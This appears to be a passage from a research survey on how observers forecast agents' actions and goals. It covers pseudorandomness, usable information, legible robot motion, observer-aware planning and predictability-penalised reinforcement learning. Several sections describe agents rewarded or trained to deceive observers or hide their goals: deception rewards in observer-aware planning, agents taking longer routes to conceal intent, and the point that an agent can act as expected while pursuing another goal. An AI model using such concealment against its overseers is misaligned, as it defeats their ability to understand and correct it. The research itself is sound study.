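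An observer who has the program but not the seed could, in principle, apply the voting rule to every possible seed. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match, so that player is in effect forecasting the other. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows that against an opponent with k random bits, a player with unlimited computing power can forecast by majority vote and be wrong at most k/2 times on average. For a 256-bit seed, that is at most 128 errors on average, however many times the agent acts, but the observer would have to check about 10⁷⁷ seeds.

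To an observer with realistic computing power, the same agent looks like a fair coin. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from true coin tosses by more than a negligible margin. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Andrew Yao proved that this kind of security is equivalent to unpredictability, a result that Budinich and Fortnow use. If an efficient observer could predict the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time, those predictions could be used to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses.

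Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on these. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) shows that if one-way functions do not exist, then in any repeated two-player zero-sum game, an efficient player can beat an opponent whose randomness grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The player gradually reconstructs the opponent's hidden randomness and plays the best response to it. The paper guarantees only a small advantage and leaves open how much an efficient player could gain.

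An agent's predictability also depends on how its computing power compares with the observer's. Budinich and Fortnow show that, under somewhat different assumptions, a player who can compute for longer than its opponent needs only about log n random bits for n rounds. The number of possible seeds is then only polynomial in n, so an observer with more computing time could try them all and predict the agent almost perfectly, even if the agent looks random to an observer with less.

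Pseudorandom agents are common because software normally makes "random" choices with a pseudorandom number generator. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues describe one such generator in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The machine learning library Jax produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. An agent that uses these numbers to pick its actions is deterministic to anyone who has the seed but looks random to everyone else.

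For an observer with unlimited computing power, 10,000 actions generated from a 256-bit seed have at most 256 bits of entropy. Those actions provide at least 9,744 bits of evidence, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that the agent is using this generator rather than a coin. An observer limited to efficient computation gets practically none of this evidence. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a quantum version of the divergence can be infinite for an unlimited observer and zero for a limited one, given the same two quantum states. It leaves the corresponding theory of mutual information to future work.

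### Usable information

Yilun Xu, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that takes the observer's limits into account in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let V be the set of forecasting rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule f takes a piece of side information x, or nothing at all, and returns a probability for every outcome y. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the lowest average log loss that any rule in V achieves:

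Hᵥ(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], over all f in V.

Hᵥ(Y) is the same quantity without side information, and the usable information from X to Y is the difference:

Iᵥ(X→Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only straight-line fits with normally distributed errors, usable information is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. It is never negative if the observer can ignore the side information, and it is zero when X and Y are independent.

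Processing can create usable information, as decrypting the intercepted messages did. A simpler example is the exclusive-or agent, which goes right whenever its last two actions differed. For an observer whose rules can use only one past action, the record has no usable information about the next action. If a column is added to the log showing whether the last two actions differed, that observer gains one bit of usable information, which an unlimited observer already had.

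Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on direction. An efficient observer can compute a pseudorandom agent's actions from its seed, so the seed carries a lot of usable information about the actions. The actions carry almost none about the seed, because the observer cannot recover the seed from them.

Recent work applies the measure to machine-learning models. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a model's internal representation may contain a lot of information about a variable, but in a form so tangled that a simple program can extract little of it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which measures how much the side information reduces the loss on one outcome. The value is negative when the observer would have done better to ignore the side information. In the two-agent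 example with ε = 0.1, an observer who has seen one left action gives left a probability of 82%. If the agent goes left again, the value is 0.71 bits. If it goes right, the value is −1.47 bits. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is the 0.320 bits found above.

Usable information is easier for a practical observer to estimate than mutual information. A weak predictor makes mutual information hard to judge, but usable information is meant to reflect the predictor's limits. Its estimation error also has a proven bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, however large the true mutual information is. The bound is loose. For predictors that give every action a probability of at least 1%, a sample of 100,000 independent pairs leaves a margin of 0.11 bits at 95% confidence, plus a term for how easily the chosen family of predictors can fit pure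 noise.

### Structure and apparent randomness

Usable information measures how much an observer gains from the past but not how complicated a model they need in order to gain it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues measure this separately. They consider all programs that can calculate the probability of the data within a time limit, and choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is its average log loss on the data X. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. Its log loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

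An agent that strictly alternates between left and right has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. For n actions of a pseudorandom agent, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is within a few bits of n if the generator is secure enough, while the epiplexity stays close to a small constant. The ordinary entropy of these actions is only the length of the seed, but no efficient observer finds anything to learn, so the shortest adequate model treats each action as a fair coin flip.

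A simple rule can also produce more structure than it contains. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few fixed rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power would calculate every future grid from the rules. An observer with less can learn which shapes recur and how they move, and a model of these shapes can be much longer than the rules. Similarly, a limited observer can need a long description to forecast the behaviour of an agent whose policy comes from a short program.

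To estimate epiplexity, one can train a neural network on the data and add up how far its loss on each new item exceeds its final loss. For an ideal observer, the same sum gives the predictive information. Finzi and colleagues consider this estimate heuristic and offer a more rigorous one, which trains one network on data generated by another and is harder to compute. The two usually rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither gives a score for each batch of training data that takes little compute, which makes it hard to train a network directly towards a chosen level of epiplexity.

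## Forecasting actions and recognising goals

People often watch an agent to work out its goal. Someone clearing a table with a robot may need to tell which cup its hand is reaching for. If they already know which cup, they need to anticipate the hand's path to keep out of its way. Motion that makes one of these tasks easier can make the other harder.

### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

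An action that is easy to forecast can still leave its goal hard to recognise. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) illustrate this with handwriting. People write their diaries in a habitual scrawl, which their friends would expect, but they write more carefully when someone else has to read the result. Similarly, when a robot reaches for one of two nearby objects, an observer expects a direct reach, which at first could be heading for either object. If the hand swings wide of the wrong object, the observer can tell sooner which one the robot is reaching for, but the path is not the one they expected.

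With only one plausible goal, the conflict disappears, because expected motion then identifies the goal as well.

### Scoring a path

To score a path, Dragan and her colleagues assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. Let C[ξ] be the cost of a path ξ, such as its length. The predictability score is

exp(−C[ξ]),

so the cheapest path to the goal is the most predictable. The legibility score is

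∫ P(G\*|ξ₀→ₜ) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

where G\* is the robot's real goal, ξ₀→ₜ is the path up to time t, and f(t) is a weight that is larger early on. This is the average probability that the observer gives to the real goal during the motion, with early moments counting most.

The observer gets that probability from Bayes' rule, treating costlier paths as exponentially less likely. The exact calculation covers every way of completing the path, but a common shortcut considers only the cheapest. If the goals start out equally likely, the shortcut gives

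P(G|ξ₀→ₜ) ∝ exp(V(start,G) − V(now,G)),

where V(x,G) is the cost of the cheapest path from x to G. The cost of the path so far drops out because it is the same for every goal.

Suppose two objects lie four metres ahead of a robot, one three metres to the left and the other three metres to the right. Each is five metres away, and each metre travelled costs one unit. If the robot heads straight for the left object, the observer gives that object a 69% probability of being the goal after one metre. If the robot moves one metre directly left instead, the probability is 77%. The whole route is then about 5.5 metres long, and its predictability score is 38% lower than the direct route's.

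In this model, more exaggeration always raises the probability that the observer assigns to the robot's goal. If the robot went ten metres to the left, far past the object, the probability would rise to 99.6%, although the route would be 18 metres long. The modelled observer only compares the goals with each other, and the model doesn't include the possibility that the robot is lost or faulty.

### Tests with people

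Dragan and Srinivasa ran two experiments with people who had no experience of robots. The motions came from a simulated point, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human. One experiment tested the models of predictability and legibility and confirmed that the two properties conflict in practice as well as in theory.

The other experiment tested motion that a planner had optimised for legibility. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how unpredictable the planner could make a path, to prevent the runaway exaggeration described above. Participants found the motion significantly more legible within that limit, but motion that exceeded it confused them and made them significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended. Some unpredictability therefore helps people recognise a goal, but only up to a limit.

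Later research supports the basic finding. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several studies in which legible motion conveyed a robot's intent better, and others in which it improved people's trust, comfort and sense of safety.

### Two goals and three moves

A smaller example allows an exact comparison in bits. An agent has a goal on its left or on its right, with equal probability, and its first move is up, left or right. The observer expects these probabilities:

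| Goal | Up | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Moving up is the most expected choice under either goal, but it leaves the left goal at 50%. Moving left is half as likely under the left goal, yet it raises that goal's probability to 75%. On average, the first move carries

I(A;G) = H(A) − H(A|G) ≈ 1.3710 − 1.2955 = 0.0755 bits

about the goal G. This is small because the agent usually moves up, and that tells the observer nothing.

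The order of the moves can affect legibility without affecting predictability. If the same probabilities apply at every step, "up, left" and "left, up" each have a probability of 18% under the left goal. An observer who sees "left, up" gives the left goal a probability of 75% after each step, while one who sees "up, left" gives it 50% after the first step and 75% after the second. If the first step counts twice as much as the second, the legibility score is 75% for "left, up" and 58% for "up, left".

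The formula for I(A;G) also shows why knowing that an agent is deterministic is not enough to tell how much its actions reveal about its goal. The table gives the formula's two terms, in bits, for three other agents whose policies the observer knows.

| First move | H(A), goal unknown | H(A\|G), goal known | Information about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always towards the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
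| Random choice between two moves that only this goal would produce | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The agent that always starts upward has a perfectly predictable first move, which reveals nothing about its goal. The random agent might choose with equal probability between left and diagonally left when its goal is on the left, and between right and diagonally right when its goal is on the right. An observer who knows the goal will still mispredict half of its first moves, but one who doesn't can identify the goal with certainty from any of them.

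If the goal fully determines the move, H(A|G) is zero and the information the move gives about the goal equals H(A). An observer who doesn't know the goal can then learn about it only from moves they could not have forecast with certainty.

### How the goal limits what past actions add

Past actions can help an observer forecast the next one by revealing the goal. Under one condition, this is the only way they can help. Let B be the past actions, A′ the next action, and S′ the state in which the agent chooses it. The condition is that once the goal and the state are known, the next action is independent of the past ones:

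I(B;A′|S′,G) = 0.

This is true of an agent that keeps one goal and has no other memory. For an observer who knows the state, the past actions are then related to the next one only through the goal, so the data processing inequality gives

I(B;A′|S′) ≤ I(B;G|S′).

For an observer who sees the state, past and next actions therefore cannot share more information than the past actions carry about the goal.

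An agent's moves may share far less information with each other than with its goal. Suppose the agent in the two-goal example keeps the same move probabilities at every step, regardless of its state. Its first move carries 0.0755 bits about the goal but only 0.007 bits about the second move, because the second move is only weakly related to the goal. For an agent that always moves towards its goal, both values are one bit.

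The inequality can fail if the observer does not see the state. The agent in the hallway with two doors has only one goal, to push the lever the correct way, so its choice of door provides no information about the goal. But that choice provides one bit of information about the push to an observer who cannot see which room the agent entered. Once the observer sees the room, knowing the choice of door does not improve the forecast.

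The inequality can also fail if the agent has a lasting habit, such as that of the fixed-order robot in the maze experiment. Participants could see the robot's goal, so its early moves revealed nothing about the goal, but those moves still helped to forecast later ones. The inequality holds again if G includes both the habit and the goal. For an agent that alternates between two actions, the changing contents of its memory belong in S′ instead.

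An observer can use the inequality as a test. If past actions share more information with the next action than with the goal, and estimation error cannot explain the excess, then something besides the goal and the visible state connects the actions.

### Explicability

An observer may recognise a goal and still find the agent's way of pursuing it strange. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, sort the measures that researchers had proposed for this area into a common scheme:

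| Property | What the observer knows | What makes a plan score well |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | The goal | It is close to what the observer would expect |
| Predictability | The goal and the start of the plan | Few ways of completing it remain |
| Legibility | A list of possible goals | Few goals remain that would explain it |

Their explicability is close to what Dragan and her colleagues call predictability, so the same word can refer to different measures in different papers.

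A plan can be explicable without being predictable. For example, the earlier robot must cross a room in four moves right and four moves down. An observer who expects efficiency would accept any of the 70 shortest paths. After the first move, 35 of those paths remain possible, and the observer cannot tell which one the robot will take.

Conversely, a plan can become predictable without being explicable. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot takes a detour because its outstretched arm might hit a wall. An observer who does not know about the arm expects the robot to go straight. Once the detour has begun, there is only one way to complete it, so the observer can predict the rest of the route even though it still makes no sense to them.

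Chakraborti and colleagues point out that an agent can behave exactly as an observer expects, and even achieve the expected goal, while really doing something else. An observer who forecasts an agent's actions correctly may therefore still be wrong about its goal.

All three measures depend on a model of what the observer expects. For a moving arm, it is reasonable to guess that the observer expects it to prefer short paths. People's expectations differ much more for tasks with many steps, so some researchers learn the model from people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will suit each individual, and they note that almost all the other work they survey assumes a perfectly rational observer.

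*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) models an observer who considers the goals an agent might have and also the possibility that it acts at random. The agent is explicable to the extent that the observer rejects the possibility of random action. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach into a single framework based on how the observer's beliefs change.

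This extra possibility makes a large difference in the two-goal example. Suppose the observer gives equal probability to the left goal, the right goal and an agent that picks all three moves equally often. Probabilities after the first move are as follows:

| First move | Left goal | Right goal | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Left | 41% | 14% | 45% |

Moving left still helps to rule out the right goal, but it makes the left goal hardly more probable than moving up does. It mostly raises the probability that the agent is random. This may partly explain why exaggerated motion in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment made participants less confident.

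### Planning for an observer's beliefs

A planner that chooses actions for their effect on an observer needs a reward that depends on the observer's beliefs. Miura and Zilberstein (2021) add such a reward to the Markov decision process in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*. The designer lists the types of agent that the observer considers possible, which may differ in goals, intentions or abilities. The designer also specifies a rule that converts the history of states and actions into the observer's beliefs about the agent's type, and a reward for each belief.

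Different rewards make an agent legible, explicable or deceptive. For legibility, the reward increases as the observer becomes more certain of the agent's true type. For explicability, the reward includes a penalty equal to the probability that the agent is acting at random. For deception, the agent is rewarded when the observer believes it has a false goal, or when the observer remains unsure. If the agent is rewarded for keeping the observer unsure, the reward must also include progress on the task, since otherwise the agent could succeed by doing nothing.

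In their experiments, the modelled observer applies Bayes' rule and expects the agent to follow a softmax policy. They took this model from psychologists who had found that its results correlate well with people's ratings of an agent's possible goals.

One example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk who does not know whether the car has detected them. An efficient car might stay fast and stop late, but the most legible policy for a car that has detected the pedestrian is to brake immediately and keep braking until it stops. In another example, a robot can stack four lettered blocks to spell ARMS or RAMS. The most efficient first step is the same for both words. The most legible policy for ARMS starts by putting R on A, after which RAMS takes more effort to build than ARMS.

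Combining rewards moderates this behaviour. In a maze with two possible goals, an agent that plans only for legibility makes a detour away from the wrong one. Moving away from both goals makes it look more like a random agent, so an agent that also plans for explicability makes a smaller detour.

Such planning is hard because the observer's belief depends on the agent's whole history. The planner in the maze experiment avoided this difficulty because its modelled observer already knew the goal. Miura and Zilberstein prove that the problem over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete when a Bayesian observer is unsure of the agent's type. Problems in this class need only a moderate amount of memory, but no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time.

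Approximate methods can still help. An exact search failed to solve some of Miura and Zilberstein's problems within an hour, including legibility in the maze. A method that samples possible futures improved on the ordinary optimal policy in every problem except one, where that policy was already the most explicable. They measured success by the modelled observer's beliefs and left tests with people to later work. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) develops further approximations that divide the observer's possible beliefs into a grid.

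### Training agents to reveal or hide their goals

An agent can also learn to reveal or hide its goal without any model of the observer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train agents to maximise

E[reward] + β I(A;G|S).

The agent gains by revealing its goal if the weight β is positive, and by hiding it if β is negative. To calculate the information I(A;G|S), the method takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy for its present goal and its average policy over all goals, then averages this divergence over goals and states.

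The method was tested on a five-by-five grid with a possible goal in each of the top corners. Agents were rewarded for reaching the correct corner and penalised for reaching the wrong one. Agents trained to reveal the goal mostly moved left or right immediately. Agents trained to hide it went up as far as they could before turning, which took no more steps than turning early. While such an agent is going up, an observer who knows its policy can forecast its moves but learns nothing about its goal.

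Strouse and colleagues then trained a second agent, which had to work out the goal by watching the first. They used five copies of each kind of first agent, trained ten second agents to watch each copy, and kept the best of the ten. The second agent took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the first was hiding it than when the first was revealing it. When the first agent was trained to do neither, the results fell in between, closer to the revealing case.

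An agent can also benefit from taking a longer route to hide its goal. In another game, each agent needed a key to open the correct door. The first agent could use a key that fitted only that door or take a longer route to a master key, which fitted both doors and so did not reveal its goal. When the first agent had no incentive to hide its goal, it took the shortest route, and the second agent beat or tied with it almost every time. When it had an incentive, it fetched the master key about half the time, and the second agent beat or tied with it in much less than half of the games.

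Even when an agent's actions carry a lot of information about its goal, an observer with limited computing power may fail to infer the goal. An observer who suspects deception may also interpret the actions differently. In Miura and Zilberstein's example, an agent heads for one of two goals in order to mislead, and an observer who knows about the ploy may conclude that the agent wants the other.

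### The trade-off in recent robotics

Many earlier methods for legible motion produced only the most legible path they could find, even when the goal was already obvious. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, made legibility adjustable. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path over many small steps. Its legibility setting ranges from −1 for the most ambiguous motion to 1 for the most legible. In one simulated test, an arm reached for one of two blocks. At the highest setting, its path scored 3.88 on a measure of distance from the wrong block. An earlier method designed for legibility scored 3.85, and a model that ignored legibility scored 3.05.

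Shi and colleagues describe the midpoint of the scale as the most predictable motion. However, they place paths on the scale by legibility rank alone, so the midpoint is a path of middling legibility, which may not be what people expect. They tested the method only in simulation and plan to test it with people.

In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) have a robot use exaggerated, legible motion only when the scene is ambiguous. They call a scene ambiguous if, along the efficient path, the real goal's probability does not exceed that of some other goal by a set margin. Because the robot has to decide quickly, it approximates this test by drawing an ellipse from its current position towards its target and checking whether another possible target falls inside. If one does, the robot switches to legible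 motion. Otherwise, it takes an efficient path.

Jacquet Crétides and colleagues report that, in simulated reaching and navigation, the method makes motion more legible in ambiguous scenes and keeps it efficient in unambiguous ones. They too measure legibility by distance from the wrong target. This shows that the robot stays clear of that target, but not that people recognise the robot's goal sooner.

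A robot may also have several observers with different interests, and a path that reveals its goal to a colleague may also reveal it to a competitor. The single-observer scores above do not address this problem. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers motion planning for more than one observer, including both legible and illegible motion.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose evaluating robots for both predictability and legibility, because a person may know which cup a robot is reaching for and still be startled when it jerks or suddenly changes its route. Their predictability score is the average log probability per step that people would give to the robot's path if they knew its goal. They suggest learning these expectations from human demonstrations, rather than assuming that people expect the shortest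 path, and then lowering the probability of motions that prompt people to step in and correct the robot. They have not tested the proposal, and they describe such estimates as proxies that need checking against people's reports of surprise. When motion alone cannot make the goal clear, they recommend that the robot give way or ask.

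## What predictable actions cost

A robot that gives way or keeps to an expected route usually loses a little time. Some agents would lose much more by acting predictably, because their job requires actions that an outside observer cannot foresee.

### A steady picture from erratic movements

Suppose that for each frame of a film, a shaking hand displaces the camera by X, one step left or right with equal probability, and a stabiliser responds with an action A that shifts the image sensor one step the other way. Then A = −X, so the image's position, Y = X + A, is 0 in every frame.

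An observer who cannot see the hand can predict each of the stabiliser's actions no better than a fair coin toss. Each action has one bit of entropy, and the actions have no mutual information with each other, so knowing past actions doesn't help. But the observer can forecast the image's position without error. If the motor jammed, its behaviour would be perfectly predictable, but the image would jump at random.

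The stabiliser's policy is deterministic, so anyone who sees the displacement can forecast the action. For an observer who doesn't see it, the accuracy of the forecast depends on how regularly the hand moves. If the displacement changed sides in only one frame in ten, the stabiliser would act like the signal follower that never slips, and predicting that it will repeat its last action would be right nine times in ten. The picture would be just as steady as with a less regular hand.

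### The Touchette–Lloyd inequality

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a general limit on this kind of control in 2004. Let X be the state before an agent acts, A the action, and Y the state afterwards. The limit is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A).

Here ΔH = H(X) − H(Y) is the agent's reduction in uncertainty about the state. A blind policy's actions do not depend on X; examples are always taking the same action or tossing a coin. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution of X. The last term is the mutual information between the state and the action, not between two actions.

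To prove the inequality, consider only the occasions on which the agent takes a particular action a. On those occasions the result is the same as if a blind policy had always taken a, starting from the distribution of X given a. The reduction in uncertainty is therefore at most ΔH_blind. Averaging over all actions gives

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH_blind.

Since H(Y) is at least H(Y|A), replacing H(Y|A) with H(Y) keeps the inequality true. Adding I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) to both sides then gives the result.

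For the stabiliser, ΔH_blind is zero. A fixed shift moves both possible positions by the same amount, and a random shift that ignores the hand can only add uncertainty. The stabiliser removes one bit of uncertainty, so its actions must have at least one bit of mutual information with the displacement. If the stabiliser moved the wrong way one time in ten, I(X;A) would be 0.531 bits, and the stabiliser would remove 0.431 bits of uncertainty.

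An action's entropy is at least as large as its mutual information with anything else, so

H(A) ≥ ΔH − ΔH_blind.

To control its environment better than a blind policy can, an agent must vary its actions with the environment. If each disturbance is independent of everything before it, past actions cannot reduce the uncertainty this variation creates for an observer who doesn't see the disturbance.

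The inequality limits how much uncertainty an agent can remove, but doesn't guarantee that it removes any. A stabiliser that moved in the same direction as the hand would have one bit of mutual information with the displacement but would remove no uncertainty, since the image would be two steps to the left or two to the right. A steady result also doesn't prove that an agent is reacting to anything. If the camera had a clamp that centred the lens whatever the hand did, a blind policy could remove all the uncertainty by always using it, so ΔH_blind would be at least one bit.

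Because ΔH_blind covers every starting distribution, the bound can also be very loose. A clamp that worked only against violent jolts would raise ΔH_blind even if violent jolts never happened. Entropy doesn't measure whether the result is good. A stabiliser that always left the image five steps off centre would reduce uncertainty just as much as one that always centred it.

### Forecasting a win without the moves

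Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that people cannot predict what a mind much more capable than their own will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, added in 2008 essays that they may still be able to predict the result. In chess, for example, a weak player who could predict every move of a grandmaster could play those moves and be just as strong. The weak player must therefore be unsure of at least some of the moves, but can still be confident that the grandmaster will win.

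An agent's actions can be much harder to predict than their outcome. Suppose a spectator can narrow each of a champion's 40 moves to three equally likely candidates. The moves then have about 63 bits of entropy, while the result has only 0.29 bits if the champion wins 95% of such games. Many different games end in the same result because the champion adapts to the opponent's moves, as the stabiliser adapts to the hand.

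The argument limits what a weak player can work out without help. Someone with a copy of a chess program can predict all its moves by running it, without understanding any of them. Even a weak player can foresee some of a champion's moves, such as an obvious recapture.

Forecasting the outcome requires knowing what the agent is trying to do. A spectator who didn't know that the champion had agreed to lose would confidently predict a win, and the champion's skill would make the loss more certain. Relying on such a forecast is riskier outside chess, because in chess the aim is usually clear and a long record of games shows who is stronger. An agent in a new situation may have no comparable record, and an observer may have inferred its goal from actions that fit several goals.

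We can also forecast an agent's goal correctly without knowing how the agent will reach it. The more routes there are to the same result, the less we can infer about which one the agent will take. The rules of chess exclude nearly every harmful way of winning, but a delivery robot that will almost certainly arrive could still drive across a flower bed on the way.

### Unpredictability as a defence

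In matching pennies, being predictable costs an agent money directly. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner one unit, and the agent wins when the two choices of heads or tails differ, so its opponent wins by forecasting it correctly. If the agent picks heads with probability p and the opponent knows p, the opponent always guesses the likelier side. The agent's average winnings per round are then

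−|2p − 1|.

The agent loses an average of 0.2 units a round at p = 0.6 and 0.8 units at p = 0.9. It breaks even only if it chooses by tossing a fair coin, and this works against every opponent who cannot see the toss.

An agent that uses both sides equally often can still be predictable. If it repeats its last choice nine times in ten, it shows heads half the time, but an opponent who notices the habit wins nine rounds in ten, so the agent again loses 0.8 units a round on average.

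The mutual information between an agent's actions sets a minimum for this loss. If the best forecast from the past actions B is wrong with probability w, the agent loses 1 − 2w units per round. With two choices, w is at most half the uncertainty that remains, so

loss ≥ 1 − H(A′|B) ≥ I(A′;B).

The agent loses at least one unit per round to the best possible opponent for each bit of information that its past actions give about its next one. The agent that usually repeats itself loses 0.8 units per round, above the minimum of 0.531. This result assumes that the opponent can find and use the pattern in the agent's actions. If the agent used a good pseudorandom generator, an opponent with limited computing power could not find the pattern.

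A player loses nothing by flipping a fair coin in matching pennies, because neither side is better in itself. A security robot has a harder choice, because an unpredictable route may be longer or more dangerous. In *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018) find the policy that makes an agent's path as unpredictable as possible while the agent still completes a task with a required probability. The task is written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "reach the target eventually, and never enter an unsafe area".

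The best policy may need to choose some branches more often than others. Suppose one branch leads straight to an exit and the other leads to a second junction with two more exits. Choosing evenly at both junctions gives the three paths probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. Taking the second branch two times in three makes all three paths equally likely and raises the entropy to 1.585 bits. Savas and colleagues show that finding the best policy is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum. A computer can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

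Savas and colleagues maximise the total entropy of the path, but by this measure an agent can look very unpredictable while doing almost nothing. Suppose an agent leaves its starting point with probability δ at each step and otherwise waits. Its total entropy is h(δ)/δ bits, where h is the binary entropy function. That is 2 bits for δ = 0.5 and 8.1 bits for δ = 0.01, and it grows without limit as δ approaches zero. In such cases, Savas and colleagues can limit the expected time until the task is finished.

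The simulated observer knows the task and the agent's probabilities. At each step, it asks yes-or-no questions about where the agent went, starting with the most likely place. In one test, the agent had to reach a target in a randomly generated environment with 200 states, and could succeed at most 75% of the time. As the required success rate fell, the observer needed more questions to follow the agent. When the requirement was 50%, it needed twice as many questions as it did with a randomising method from 2006. The agent gave up as much as a third of its successes to make its path less predictable.

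A more demanding task leaves less room for randomness. In a grid, the agent's entropy and the number of questions both fell as the agent had to visit more places in a fixed order, with the same limit on expected time. The drop was sharpest when the required stops forced the agent along an S-shaped route.

The observer in these tests watches the agent but never tries to intercept it, and Savas and colleagues leave active opponents to later work. Jarne Ornia and colleagues cite several successors, including a 2022 extension to agents that see only part of the state and methods from 2023 for teams of patrolling robots. They point out that this line of work requires a complete model of the environment.

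### Training for predictable states

Jarne Ornia and colleagues' 2023 method has the opposite aim and learns the model as it goes. The agent maximises its usual reward minus k times the entropy rate of its states, where k determines how much reward it will give up for predictability.

The first step is to treat the entropy rate as an average cost, which reinforcement learning already has methods for minimising. In a Markov decision process with a fixed policy, uncertainty about the next state depends only on the current state, so the entropy rate is the long-run average of H(S′|s), the uncertainty about the next state S′ from each state s that the agent visits.

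These methods need a cost that depends only on the state and the action, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues use the stand-in from their proof that some deterministic policy minimises the entropy rate,

c(s,a) = H(S′|s,a),

the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. On average it is never higher than the real uncertainty, and for a deterministic policy the two are equal, so a deterministic policy that minimises the stand-in also minimises the entropy rate.

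The agent still has to estimate the entropy penalty. While it practises, it trains a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the entropy rises with the logarithm of their variance, so larger errors mean a higher penalty. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use the logarithm of the squared error as their estimate. The agent also learns how each action affects the penalty in the long run, since a predictable action may lead to states where its behaviour is harder to predict. Each update then moves the policy towards more reward and less uncertainty.

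The stand-in leaves out uncertainty from the agent's own random choices. In an environment where every action has only one possible result, it is zero for all policies, including one that chooses every action at random. Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider this an advantage because it does not directly discourage the agent from exploring. The omission also means that training may settle on a random policy, since they prove only that a deterministic minimiser exists.

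The method also measures the predictability of states rather than of actions. The camera stabiliser would receive no extra penalty for its erratic movements, because the result of each is certain once the displacement is known.

### Slower on the highway, faster at the roundabout

In one test, a simulated car earned reward for driving fast on a crowded highway and lost reward for collisions. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared PPO, a standard training algorithm, with a version that included the predictability cost at a weight of 0.5:

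| | Plain training | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate | −0.88 | −1.51 |
| Average speed | 5.62 | 5.06 |
| Episode length | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Reward per episode | 18.88 | 21.03 |
| Reward per time step | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The last row is the reward divided by the episode length. The entropy rates can be negative because the states are continuous, and only the difference between them matters here. If the logarithms are natural, a fall of 0.63 means the model's typical squared forecasting error nearly halved.

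The more predictable car slowed down and stopped overtaking. It earned 8% less reward per time step, but its episodes lasted 21% longer, presumably because it crashed less often, so its total reward was 11% higher. The totals also varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.05 instead of 6.74.

The improvement shows that plain training had not found the best way to drive, since an extra penalty cannot raise the total reward of an agent that has already maximised it. It also shows that the penalty for unpredictability happened to push the car towards more cautious driving. A penalty weight of 0.1 achieved most of the effect, with an entropy rate of −1.43 and a reward of 21.05.

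At a roundabout, the same penalty had the opposite effect on speed. The cars drove through as fast as possible because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty, and leaving sooner reduced it. A car trained this way avoids situations that its model predicts badly, which doesn't always mean driving cautiously. One group of agents reached an entropy rate of −2.13 at an average speed of 3.75 but earned a reward of only 17.99, while another earned 29.26 with an entropy rate of −0.23. Rewards varied widely within both groups.

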